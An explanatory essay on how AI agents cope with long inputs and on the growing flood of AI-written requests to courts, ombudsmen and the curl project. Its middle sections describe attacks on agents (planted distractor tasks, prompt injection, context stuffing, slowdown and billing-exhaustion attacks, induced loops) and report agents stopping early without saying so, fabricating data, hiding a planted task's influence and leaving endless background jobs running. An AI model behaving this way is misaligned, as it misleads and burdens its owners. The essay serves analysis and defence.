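In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that require two facts from different places, and had them cite the lines they used. Checking the citations catches models that answer correctly by luck or from memory. With an input of about 2,000 tokens, every leading model they tested got both the answer and the citations right in at least 98% of trials. In other tests with two relevant lines, models sometimes cited only part of the evidence. They also became much less reliable when the text contradicted what they had learned in training.

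Searching first and reading only the matches does not reliably solve this problem. Banerjee and colleagues found that a search program was far more likely to retrieve at least one of the necessary passages than all of them. For example, to learn whether anyone with headaches lives in a block whose boiler failed its inspection, the housing office needs both the tenants' messages and the inspection report, but a search for "headaches" finds only the messages. As the researchers acknowledge, their experiment does not fairly compare searching with reading everything. The models with long inputs received all the relevant articles plus 20 others, while the search program had to look through 609.

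Other tests require a model to use almost everything in the input. Oolong, which Arjmandi used, gives the model a list of labelled items, none of them distractors, and asks which label is the most or least common. Arjmandi cut the lists to a quarter of their length and marked the answers against the shorter lists. None of the three Claude models did significantly better or worse. With about 110 questions per model, the test could have missed a change of several points, but the results don't suggest that length was the main obstacle to counting.

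Another test, GraphWalks, lists thousands of links between points and asks which points lie within a certain number of steps of a given point. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 0.70, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly less. Removing three quarters of the list, all links that could not affect the answer, did not significantly change any model's score. The surplus links don't appear to have caused the models' errors. A shorter input may help a housing office less when it wants a weekly count of complaints by block than when it wants to find a single message.

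These tests are harder to interpret than searches because a longer input usually means more work. If an agent must list every flat without heating, it has to make more correct decisions with 200 complaints than with 20. Suppose it handles each complaint correctly 99% of the time, however long the input is. Its whole list will be right 82% of the time with 20 complaints, but only 13% of the time with 200. A test that marks the whole list right or wrong would then show a steep decline with length, even though the agent was just as accurate on each complaint.

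### Acting over many steps

The tests so far give the model all its input at once, but an agent has to decide what to open, and each thing it opens stays in its context while it works on the rest. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 office tasks of this kind, which use imitations of services such as email, calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In one, the agent must collect exam dates from a course website and from emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the amount of material grows. A program checks whether the final result is entirely correct.

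| Model | 8,000 tokens of material | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

These models date from late 2025, and their successors may do much better. Part of the decline came from overflow, because Opus 4.5 could hold only 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek 130,000, and the test dropped the oldest text when a run exceeded the limit. But Gemini, with a window of about a million tokens, declined too. Some tasks also involved more work as the input grew, since more courses mean more exams to enter without a mistake.

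Zeng and colleagues read the failed runs and found errors they rarely saw with less material. One agent used the exam dates from the website and ignored those in the emails. Another was told to keep a file's column names, but never opened the file and made up the names. Another read a machine's vibration correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

The most worrying error for an agent reading a mailbox is stopping early. One agent, asked to find all the products in a shop that met certain conditions, fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Stopping early seems to have been common. Beyond about 96,000 tokens of material, most agents hardly increased their number of tool calls, even as the amount left to read kept growing. In the housing office, such an agent might open 100 of the 600 messages and report that nothing was urgent.

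Zeng and colleagues found that every model they tested did better when the agent could write a small program that called the tools and returned only the result. With 128,000 tokens of material, scores rose from 38.7% to 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.7% to 24.0% for DeepSeek. The program keeps most of the raw text out of the context, and it goes through every page because its loop doesn't end early. It suits a task such as listing all messages that mention heating, but it would miss a hazard it wasn't written to detect.

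Agents on long web searches can fail differently, by giving up or offering answers they have not confirmed. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models questions that can take dozens of searches to answer. They sorted the outcomes by whether the answer was right and whether the agent expressed doubt in its last reasoning. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 answered 34% correctly and gave a confident wrong answer to only 8%. It gave up on 39%, and for another 20% it gave a wrong answer while admitting that it had not confirmed it. No run on that set reached the limit of the context window, and the average run used about 67,000 tokens, a third of what the model could hold.

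Giving up and doubtful wrong answers became more common as runs grew longer. Hard questions may cause both long runs and failure, so Xia and colleagues compared two sets of questions. GLM-4.7 gave up 24% of the time on a set where its runs averaged 96,000 tokens and 12% of the time on one where they averaged 44,000, even though it got more answers right on the first set (66% against 56%). This weakens the explanation based on difficulty but does not rule it out, because one set involved searching a fixed collection of documents and the other the open web.

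Their deletion experiment is better evidence. When they kept only the last three rounds in the agent's context, the agent almost never gave up or offered a doubtful wrong answer, but many more runs ended with no answer because it had lost track of what it had already done. Deleting only the agent's earlier reasoning made the runs longer but still reduced giving up and doubtful wrong answers overall. Length alone therefore can't explain these two failures, and what the context contains must matter.

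Xia and colleagues call this context rot, but some of this behaviour may be sensible. A record of 40 failed searches gives an agent some reason, which it would otherwise lack, to think that the 41st will fail. Runs in which the agent gave up did contain a larger share of steps without progress. Admitting doubt is also far from the worst outcome. If an agent tells the housing office that it could not work out which flat smells of gas, somebody can ring the tenants, whereas the agent that stopped after 100 products gave no sign that it had left anything unread.

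## Attacks that distract, dilute or exhaust an agent

An attacker can write text that does more harm than ordinary clutter, and how much more depends on what the attacker controls. A stranger who emails the housing office controls one message at a time, while someone who runs a website or tool the agent uses controls everything that site or tool returns. None of the attacks below requires breaking into the agent's computer.

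### Planted tasks

In 2023, researchers found that an irrelevant sentence in a school mathematics problem could lead a language model to the wrong answer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a planted task can take over that working as well as the answer.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested six of these models. Their attacker could add text to the user's message but could neither read nor change the standing instructions. The added text contained an unrelated task and an instruction to do it. Some tasks were simple sums, and others were competition mathematics, programming problems or logic puzzles. Each conflicted with the real task, so a model could not complete both. The researchers measured how often the model still got the real task right:

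| Model | Knowledge questions, no attack | With planted sums | With planted competition maths | Tool use, no attack | With planted programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0% | 89.9% | 88.2% | 55.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | under 1% | under 1% | 49.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | under 1% | 3.5% | 55.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 16.8% | 17.8% | 56.4% | 40.2% |
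| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9% | 2.8% | 11.3% | 28.0% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 49.4% | 45.2% | 32.9% | 20.2% |

Under attack, Claude lost about ten points on the knowledge questions and hardly any on tool use. DeepSeek-R1 was the second best of the six models on knowledge questions without an attack, but it got almost none of them right under attack. The larger Qwen model was also less robust than the smaller one, so being good at the real task did not protect a model.

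On the knowledge questions, simple sums did about as much harm as competition mathematics, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is not the main factor. In their comparison, ordinary prompt injections, which contained an instruction but no puzzle, also brought DeepSeek-R1 below 1% and Qwen3-8B down to 1.6%. These two models therefore seem to have failed mostly because they followed an injected instruction, whatever it asked for.

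Results differed on tool use, the test closest to an agent's work. Ordinary injections barely lowered scores, leaving DeepSeek-R1 at 46.2% and Qwen3-8B at 55.4%. Planted sums lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 38.4%, and planted programming problems lowered it to 9.2%. So a demanding task can add to the harm done by the instruction that comes with it. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote about 4,000 tokens per question when given the programming problems, compared with 347 without an attack, so the same text both distracted the model and increased its compute use.

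The agent's owner may not notice the distraction. A second model sorted the distracted responses by how openly they showed the planted task's influence. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses and 30% of Claude's, the reasoning followed the planted task but the final answer gave no sign of it. If the housing office asks its agent to compare two contractors' bids and one contains planted text, the staff might see only a recommendation that shows no trace of that text. In a similar test, where the model had to pick the better of two answers, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 1.2% or less, which is far worse than guessing, as one would expect if the planted text decided the verdict. Claude's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 79.9% at worst.

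As a defence, the researchers fine-tuned four of the smaller models on about 5,100 correct answers to prompts with planted tasks. They then used 1,500 pairs of good and bad answers to teach the models to prefer the good ones. Under attack, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 4.5% to 57.8%, compared with 84.0% when there was no attack. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained only nine points, to 39%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first stage. The training used the same kinds of planted task as the test, so it may protect less well against new kinds.

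The paper also argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models easier to distract, but in its table the model with this training did better under every planted task. The column headings may have been swapped, since the text would then match the figures. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is not good evidence for either view.

### Filling the context window

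Context stuffing means filling a page with so much text that the agent's instructions drop out of the context window or lose their influence. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a tool that generates hostile web pages and records whether an AI browser clicks a forbidden link. The attacker controls only the page. Cohen reports that stuffing began to work when the page took up more than 60% to 70% of the window, with success rising sharply beyond that.

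A web page would have to be very long, about 450,000 words, to fill 60% of a million-token window. The free Gemini app's window would be 60% full after 48 of the housing office's messages.

This threshold is weak evidence, however, because it appears in a single sentence that gives neither the model nor the number of trials. The test used a simplified agent that Cohen built. The paper's summary also reports failure rates of 58% to 74% for AI browsers and extensions, but its main text calls these figures an illustrative projection. The threshold is also hard to explain by overflow alone, because a page that fills 65% of the window pushes nothing out unless other text fills the rest. OpenClaw supplies its standing instructions again on every turn, so overflow there would probably remove old mail before it removed those instructions.

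*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests dilution more carefully, with 12 models and 4,416 trials. Each model worked through a scripted conversation about a server fault. Early on it read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. The attacker could only register extra tools for the agent. There were 20 of these tools, and their descriptions contained no malicious instructions but added about 10,000 tokens.

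The extra tools affected some models more than others. Averaged over six conversation lengths, the share of trials in which the model broke at least one rule rose from 33% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 19% to 27% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 21% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in 2 of 185 trials with the extra tools, and GPT-4o mini broke at least one in every trial, with or without them.

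Gamage also gave Gemini and Llama slightly longer descriptions of dull monitoring tools. These did no measurable harm to Llama and had only 38% of the original effect on Gemini. The subject of the added text therefore mattered more than its length, which fits Liu's finding that competing text does more harm than neutral filler.

In the paper, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth. These conversations did not include the extra tools, so ordinary work was enough to cause the drop. The model still included the incident number every time. If the housing office checked its agent's replies only for a reference number, it could wrongly believe that the agent was following all its rules.

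Nobody has shown that a ban on giving out tenants' phone numbers would fade as a ban on bullet points did. Gamage tested only formatting rules, and each time the model broke one, the violation stayed in the conversation, where the model could copy it. The model also read the rules in a file it opened during the task, a weaker position than standing instructions usually have.

Attackers have also used long inputs to weaken models' safety training, but the effect varies by model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that padding made Grok 4 Fast refuse fewer harmful requests and GPT-4.1-nano refuse more, and did not lower GPT-5's refusal rate.

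### Slow answers and large bills

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that makes an agent very slow but leaves its result correct, so the owner may be less likely to notice than if the task had failed. The attacker controls a web page and a short piece of text in something the agent reads, such as an email. The text leads the agent to the page, where a demanding problem delays it before it returns to its task.

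Under attack, an email agent using Llama 3.1 70B took 335 seconds per task instead of 30 and wrote about ten times as much reasoning. It completed 96% of tasks correctly, compared with 95% without the attack, but each test had only 50 tasks, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Shopping agents and computer-use agents slowed down by similar factors.

The attack worked more often when the attacker had more access to the model. It worked on 86% of email tasks with full access to Llama's inner workings, and on 42% through GPT-3.5 Turbo's public interface. Text prepared on Llama and reused unchanged against shopping agents worked on 21% of tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 26% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

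Preparation also costs money. For a shopping task with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the search for the short text cost $9.75. The search for the page's content used almost 20 million tokens, which would cost at least another $9.80 at the prices Li and colleagues list. The attack delayed the task by about two and a half minutes. Reusing the text would spread the cost, but it worked only 19% of the time on other shopping tasks. The attack therefore seems worth the money only to someone who cares a great deal about delaying one particular task.

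An attacker who controls a tool's results can do more financial damage. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that take over the results of a tool the owner has already approved, such as a document search. The results look plausible but contain padding and give the agent a reason to keep calling the tool. The model processes all the earlier results again on each call, as with the office's 600 messages in a single session, so a long session soon becomes expensive.

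The main tests covered six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Among 69 attack sessions with known prices, the median cost was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents.

But the ordinary sessions had a different task, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the padding alone. When the researchers compared four-turn sessions, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and one attack slightly lowered it for one provider. Most of the extra cost in the main tests probably came from sessions running much longer. The crudest attack never kept Llama 3.3 going for more than two turns, while attacks that started gently or were spread out lasted longer and cost more.

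Some studies report much larger multiples. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a simulated environment in which an attacker who controlled a tool server raised the cost of a query up to 658-fold and its token use to more than 60,000. If both figures describe the same query, the ordinary version used about 90 tokens. At the price of the cheap Google model mentioned earlier, 60,000 tokens of output cost 15 cents. *BenchOverflow* (2026) describes a 2025 attack, OverThink, in which decoy problems in retrieved text slowed reasoning models 18-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another. An owner needs to know the starting amount to work out from such multiples how much money or time is at risk.

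A hard limit on spending is the obvious defence. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose one that counts input and output tokens across all the agent's calls to the model. They wrote in November 2026 that there was still no systematic defence against these attacks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues read the code of 95 public projects that connect tools to agents. They found some relevant safeguard in 17 and a cost limit in only one, though such a limit is better placed in the program that runs the agent.

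A limit prevents a runaway bill, but an attacker can use up the allowance and stop the agent's work. If the housing office set one limit for the whole day, a single hostile email could leave the gas report unread. A separate limit for each message would contain the damage, but could cut off a message that needs long work. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off for a shopping agent. Stopping any run with unusually long reasoning cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 58%, but also ended 28% of ordinary tasks. Discarding pages that looked irrelevant did similar damage to ordinary tasks.

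### Loops and full mailboxes in a live trial

Shapira and colleagues showed that an attacker may need no special preparation. In their trial, people who did not own the agents wasted the owners' resources by making ordinary-sounding requests.

One researcher tried four ways to trap agents running on Kimi K2.5 in a loop. The researcher first asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. The second request made each check change the file the agent was watching. The agent started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what ten such requests would do, the agent correctly described the waste but left both programs running. On the third attempt, one agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but realized its mistake within about six minutes.

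The fourth attempt succeeded when the researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They designed a system for coordinating agents, and one of them set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. At $8 per million tokens, the conversation would have cost 48 cents, or more if the count excludes earlier text that the program resent. Neither agent ended the exchange, and the same fault could cost far more with longer messages or faster replies.

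Owners can also overreact. An earlier exchange between agents inspired this test. It alarmed one owner so much that the owner took one of the agents down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

In another test, a researcher asked two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to remember all their conversations with her. Each kept a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working properly. The agents had not told the owner about the storage burden.

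About 100 MB is not much storage, so this mail system probably had a low limit, and the attachments might have filled it even without an agent. The agents made things worse by keeping the growing files and failing to warn anyone. In the housing office, a dozen tenants sending large photographs of damp walls could fill a mailbox of that size without meaning any harm, and the next report of gas might bounce.

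A single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, as Shapira and colleagues say, but it doesn't show how often the failure would happen in normal use. In their study, twenty researchers were trying to break a handful of agents, and only one of the four attempts at a loop produced a long conversation. The 86% success rate in OTora is the share of tasks on which a prepared attack worked, not the share of emails that contain one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues state that they do not assess how common their attack is or why anyone would attempt it. An office deciding how much to spend on protection would need to know how likely an attack is and how likely it is to succeed, and these experiments provide evidence only about the likelihood of success.

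### How far the results apply to the models of late 2026

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. The most recent models they tested were Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.5. The OTora experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several open models from 2025 or earlier, and the planted-task study used models from 2025.

Results that depend on a model's judgement are the most likely to be out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already resisted most planted tasks, and further training helped much weaker models, so we shouldn't assume that DeepSeek-R1's collapse is typical of current agents. But current models' skill at finding facts in long inputs doesn't show that they are safe from planted text, since DeepSeek-R1 was also strong at its ordinary tasks. Showing that would require running the attacks on the new models.

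Exhaustion attacks could get worse as agents improve. In the denial-of-wallet tests, the cost rose with the number of turns the agent took. In the OTora tests, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-120B slowed down by larger factors than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. An agent that stops after the first 100 products does poor work, but an attacker can't easily use it to run up a large bill. A more persistent agent would finish more long tasks, but it would also give an attacker more turns to exploit unless it got better at noticing pointless tasks.

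Other weaknesses lie in the software around the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran eight sessions with GPT-5.5, some of which had 400 tokens of padding in the tool results. The model found the right document every time. When only the first result contained padding, the program still sent that padding with each later call, and when every result did, the last call was 1,214 tokens longer than normal. The researchers did not try to keep the agent running, so this small test doesn't measure how much an attacker could make its owner pay. It does show that the owner can pay repeatedly for the same useless text even when the model does its task perfectly. When the program removed the padding before the next call, the extra cost disappeared and the model still completed the task.

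Storage limits depend even less on the model, because a mailbox of fixed size fills up whichever model reads it. A better agent could help only by removing attachments or warning the owner before the mailbox is full.

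## Institutions flooded with machine-written messages

AI makes floods of honest messages more likely because it lets ordinary people send institutions long, competent letters for almost nothing. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls this agentic flooding, which it defines as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a government service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web.

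### Eighty-four cases

The researchers had a language model look for services in 12 countries that AI use might be flooding, and it named 2,288. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to make, good evidence showed a matching change in demand, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed that change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials had pointed to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources, such as newspapers, had in the other 26.

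The true share of services that are flooded could be higher or lower than 4% (84 of 2,288). The model picked candidates that looked exposed, which raises the figure, but the last condition excluded every flooded service where nobody had spoken publicly about AI, which lowers it.

Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, though they argue that any other explanation would require many sources in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. The argument has some force, because officials see the letters. But officials' mistakes need not be independent, since an official with a rising caseload who has read about AI in the news may well attribute the rise to AI. The selection rule also excluded cases where everyone gave a different explanation.

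The number of requests rose in 50 cases, and their complexity rose in 76. Both rose in 42, so in 34 cases the requests became more complex without becoming more numerous, and an institution that only counts its mail would miss the change. Longer messages can overload an institution as much as extra ones. If the housing office's clerk needed seven minutes per message instead of six, the average wait at 8 messages an hour would rise from 24 minutes to 98. Some of the letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

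In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text cheaply and generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents filling in website forms on their own. This may be partly because officials can recognize a chatbot's prose in a long letter but can't tell whether a person or an agent ticked the boxes on a form.

Most of the senders acted in good faith. The exceptions include people in Brazil who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised groups that filed large numbers of freedom of information requests or challenges to American voter rolls. The strain so far has been moderate, with overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets but no collapse.

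### Effort as a limit and a signal

Writing to an institution used to take an evening. That effort limited the number of letters, as a higher cost of sending does in Van Zandt's model, and gave the reader some evidence that the writer was serious. Schmitz and colleagues divide the effort into learning the rules, completing the paperwork and enduring the emotional strain of dealing with officials. AI can reduce all three, and much smaller savings often increase demand. For example, when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

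Suppose 100 of the housing office's tenants have a serious problem and 900 have a minor one. The table assumes that people with serious problems are more willing to spend an hour on a letter:

| | Serious problem | Minor problem | Share of letters that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 100 | 900 | |
| Letters, if writing takes an hour | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Letters, if writing takes two minutes | 95 | 450 | 17% |

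The office now hears from 35 more tenants with serious problems, which is a gain. But it has to find the serious cases among 450 minor complaints instead of 45, and a letter's arrival is much weaker evidence of a serious problem than before.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has collected 50 kinds of message that AI has made easy to produce, from grant proposals to whistleblowers' tips. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, he gives the highest praise to a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of Yale of five million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, or 3.56 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 7% to 10.5%. But the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and callbacks fell by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work history.

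That is good evidence that letters can lose their value as a signal when writing takes little effort, because it measures the signal as well as the number of letters. Those employers had another signal to use, but a housing office has no such record for a tenant who moved in last week.

The rest of the collection is uneven, as Narayanan's own ratings and warnings show. One highly rated item reports that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025, which shows how spammers write but not that they send more. Another reports that a California security company cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. This is direct evidence that messages take less effort to write, but it comes from a single company. Narayanan also warns against relying on a blog's prediction about cold email because nobody has traced its figures to an original source.

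A thousand separate letters to a public consultation once suggested that roughly a thousand people cared enough to write, but now one person could produce them in an afternoon. The 84 cases include consultations on Japan's energy plan and on environmental assessments in Germany, where authorities dismissed some responses in batches. This saves reading time but may discard useful information, such as a letter from the only resident who knows that the site floods.

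### Three rising caseloads

German social courts hear disputes about welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that some of these courts attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI. Figures for whole states are much lower. New cases rose by almost 20% in Hesse, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026), and by 15.6% in Berlin and about 9% in Brandenburg, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026).

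Even these increases look less unusual over a longer period. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) lists 66,308 new claims in 2025, up 9.3%. But in 2018, before ChatGPT was released, claims rose 15% to 89,384. The backlog grew by 4.3% in 2025 after shrinking for four years, partly because the courts finished 5% fewer claims. If they had finished as many as in 2024, it would hardly have grown. Longer submissions might explain the slower pace, but so might a shortage of judges.

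The president of the Sozialgericht Duisburg, a social court, wrote in its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that AI was probably a major reason for a sudden rise in urgent applications, especially in the second half of the year. Yet the court's average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before. Any delay from the late surge may not appear in the average until the court has finished the affected cases.

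In Britain, the Property Ombudsman settles disputes between the public and estate or letting agents. It received 23,987 calls and email enquiries in 2025 and resolved 7,681 disputes, according to Property Reporter's *Renters' Rights Act fuels surge in ombudsman complaints*. Tenants' complaints rose by 50% in the first half of 2026. PayProp's *Agencies face rising tide of AI-generated complaints* (2026) reports that the chief ombudsman, Lesley Horton, put this down partly to AI.

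But her service had already given a different explanation for an earlier rise. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it recorded 58% more complaints than a year before, and it linked the increase to greater awareness of tenants' rights because of a new law, according to Property118's *Renters' Rights Act is already driving a surge in tenant complaints*. The two periods overlap by two months. Both explanations may well be right, but the figures don't show how much of the rise each accounts for.

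The most detailed data come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding cases brought by prisoners. These averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all of the increase came from people suing without a lawyer. Cases with lawyers did not decline, which suggests that many of the new litigants would not otherwise have sued.

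Each case also made more work for the courts. Court records list each motion, response, order and hearing as a separate entry. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, because there were more cases and each produced 38% more entries. The share of cases that courts finished within 180 days hardly changed, so a court that looked only at how long its cases took would not have noticed the extra work.

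### How much of the rise comes from AI

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to the same chatbots at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Their best evidence that it did is that litigants without lawyers took a much larger share of cases that depend mainly on a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. These litigants' share hardly changed in patent and securities cases, which require long expert work. In all but six states, the 2025 count was also higher than in any year before AI. A local change in court rules could not explain such a widespread increase, although a national change affecting only the simpler kinds of case might.

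The timing fits an AI explanation less neatly. Filings were already 18% above the long-run average in the 2023 financial year, but an AI detector that Shah and Levy ran on a sample of complaints flagged only 1% of those from 2023, compared with 18% of those from early 2026. Some people may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves, which a detector would miss. It is also possible that something else started the rise and AI added to it later.

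Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors often flag text by non-native English speakers, and that paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. False alarms seem the smaller problem here, since Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of about 800 complaints written before ChatGPT. But it could often miss AI text, in which case 18% is too low.

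Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. To get a steadier estimate, the researchers collected filings in which judges had found invented citations, an almost certain sign of AI. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. By this measure, more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI, compared with almost none from 2022.

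Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't show how many complaints AI has added. If a third of complaints contain AI text, fewer than a third may exist because of AI, since a tenant who would have sued anyway may use a chatbot to save time. To count the extra cases, researchers would have to know how many people would have filed without AI.

Some increases probably have little to do with AI. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, new civil cases in American state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, with contract disputes driving the increase. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts said administrators don't know whether AI is responsible. AI rarely turned up in federal complaints that year, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 1.2 million additional cases.

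### Requests that deserve an answer

Unlike spam, many of the extra requests to courts and ombudsmen come from people who may be right. The Housing Ombudsman, a separate British body that handles complaints about social landlords, reports a maladministration rate of 71%, so most of its findings go against the landlord. The rate among all complaints may be lower, because those that reach the ombudsman have usually gone through the landlord's own process first. Even so, an office that treated long, well-structured complaints as junk would reject many justified ones.

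The old barrier also kept out people with legitimate complaints. As Schmitz and colleagues point out, difficult procedures mostly deter people who are poor, vulnerable or uncomfortable with computers, and some governments deliberately keep procedures difficult to hold down the number of claims. A tenant who can't write a formal letter is no less likely to have a faulty boiler than one who can. When AI helps that tenant complain, the office learns from the extra mail about a problem it hadn't heard about before.

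AI also helps people send bad claims. Letting agents told their trade body, Propertymark, about complaints that cited laws no longer in force, according to Property Reporter's *AI complaints are stretching letting agents as spurious claims increase* (2026). The agents are the targets of these complaints, so they have a reason to emphasise the bad ones, but false legal citations are easy to check.

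Data on outcomes do not yet show a clear fall in quality. Shah and Levy found little change in how cases without lawyers ended. In the German state of Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the cases that courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to the Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit. Many of those cases probably began before the surge, so the decline is weak evidence about AI's effect. The win rate also leaves out 1,403 cases in which the authority conceded before the court decided.

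NRV (2026), a German judges' association, notes that judges must examine AI-written submissions as carefully as any others, and that claimants may wait longer as a result. Much of that delay falls on other claimants, including those who wrote their own letters.

### Real bugs and too few maintainers

Software projects have already received a flood of false reports, then a larger flood of mostly true ones. The clearest record comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In September 2025, the project received three or four reports of security flaws a week, and seven experienced maintainers assessed them, according to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

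At the time, curl paid a bounty to anyone who found a real flaw. People began sending AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only a little. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

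The false reports nearly disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of them as security flaws, roughly the same share as before AI. Money was clearly not the only reason people sent reports, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because AI tools were getting better at the same time.

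In May the project was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*. For several days in October it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is about 20 times the rate a year earlier. When Stenberg informally asked other free software projects whether they saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said yes.

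Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that the reports sent to curl are now typically accurate. He rejects outsiders' frequent advice to ignore the "slop" because leaving real flaws unfixed would put curl's users at risk. A housing office has the same reason to read a tenant's four-page, chatbot-written message, which may describe a dangerous gas leak.

On 5 November, an automated email from Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, reported 45 security vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers judged five to be real but minor vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, but only five deserved the urgent label of vulnerability, partly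 because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call one.

Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open. Some of the proposed patches were almost right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing reports is the larger burden. It takes hours to days, and longer for good reports than bad ones because nobody can dismiss good ones at a glance. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. So the project is short of people who can judge reports as well as people who can write fixes.

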